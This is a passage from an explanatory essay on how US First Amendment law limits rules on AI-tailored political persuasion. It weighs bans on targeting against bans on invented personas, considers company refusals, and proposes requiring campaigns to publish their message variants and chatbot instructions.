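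American lawmakers have less room than European ones because the First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than almost anything else. The leading case, *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), involved a dispute similar to the one over the road charge. The Supreme Court sided with a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a proposed school tax, and struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature. In 2012 the Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* that a statement does not lose its protection merely because it is false. In August 2025 a federal judge relied on the First Amendment to strike down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content.

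Restrictions on tailored arguments raise more than legal objections. People have always suited their arguments to their listeners, and a campaigner who talks to farmers about diesel and to students about rent does nothing wrong. A rule that stops language models from helping with this hurts those who most need the help, such as charities, and spares those who can hire a speechwriter. Officials who can ban manipulative arguments will also be tempted to classify their opponents' arguments as manipulative.

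The objection is strongest against bans on a side or a topic, since these remove arguments from the debate. It is also strong against a flat ban on targeting, as the bus charity's letter shows. It is much weaker against a ban on invented people. Readers of an anonymous leaflet can see that the name is missing, but fifty invented shopkeepers mislead them about how many people hold a view and why. Banning such inventions would not stop anyone in the town from saying what they think.

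The First Amendment restrains governments, not businesses, so a company may decline to write political letters just as a printer may. While other models are available, including ones that people can run themselves, one company's refusal does little damage to free expression but also gives voters little protection. If one company came to dominate the market, its refusals would have a larger effect on both, and its rules would matter nearly as much as a law.

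The rule that best survives the objection would let the campaign send all thousand variants but require it to publish them. A fast reader could read a thousand 200-word leaflets in about 14 hours, and another language model could compare them in minutes and list the conflicting promises. The rival campaign could then reply, and a shopkeeper could look up what the commuters were told. The EU regulation partly does this by providing for a public archive of online political adverts.

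Compulsory publication burdens speech, as the court recognised in *McIntyre* for a person acting alone. A threshold based on spending or the number of recipients would exempt such people and still cover campaigns that can afford to reach a whole town. The requirement is harder to apply to private chatbot conversations, because publishing them would expose what voters said. A campaign could instead publish its instructions to the chatbot, which would show what it had told the model to promise and to whom, but not everything the model said.
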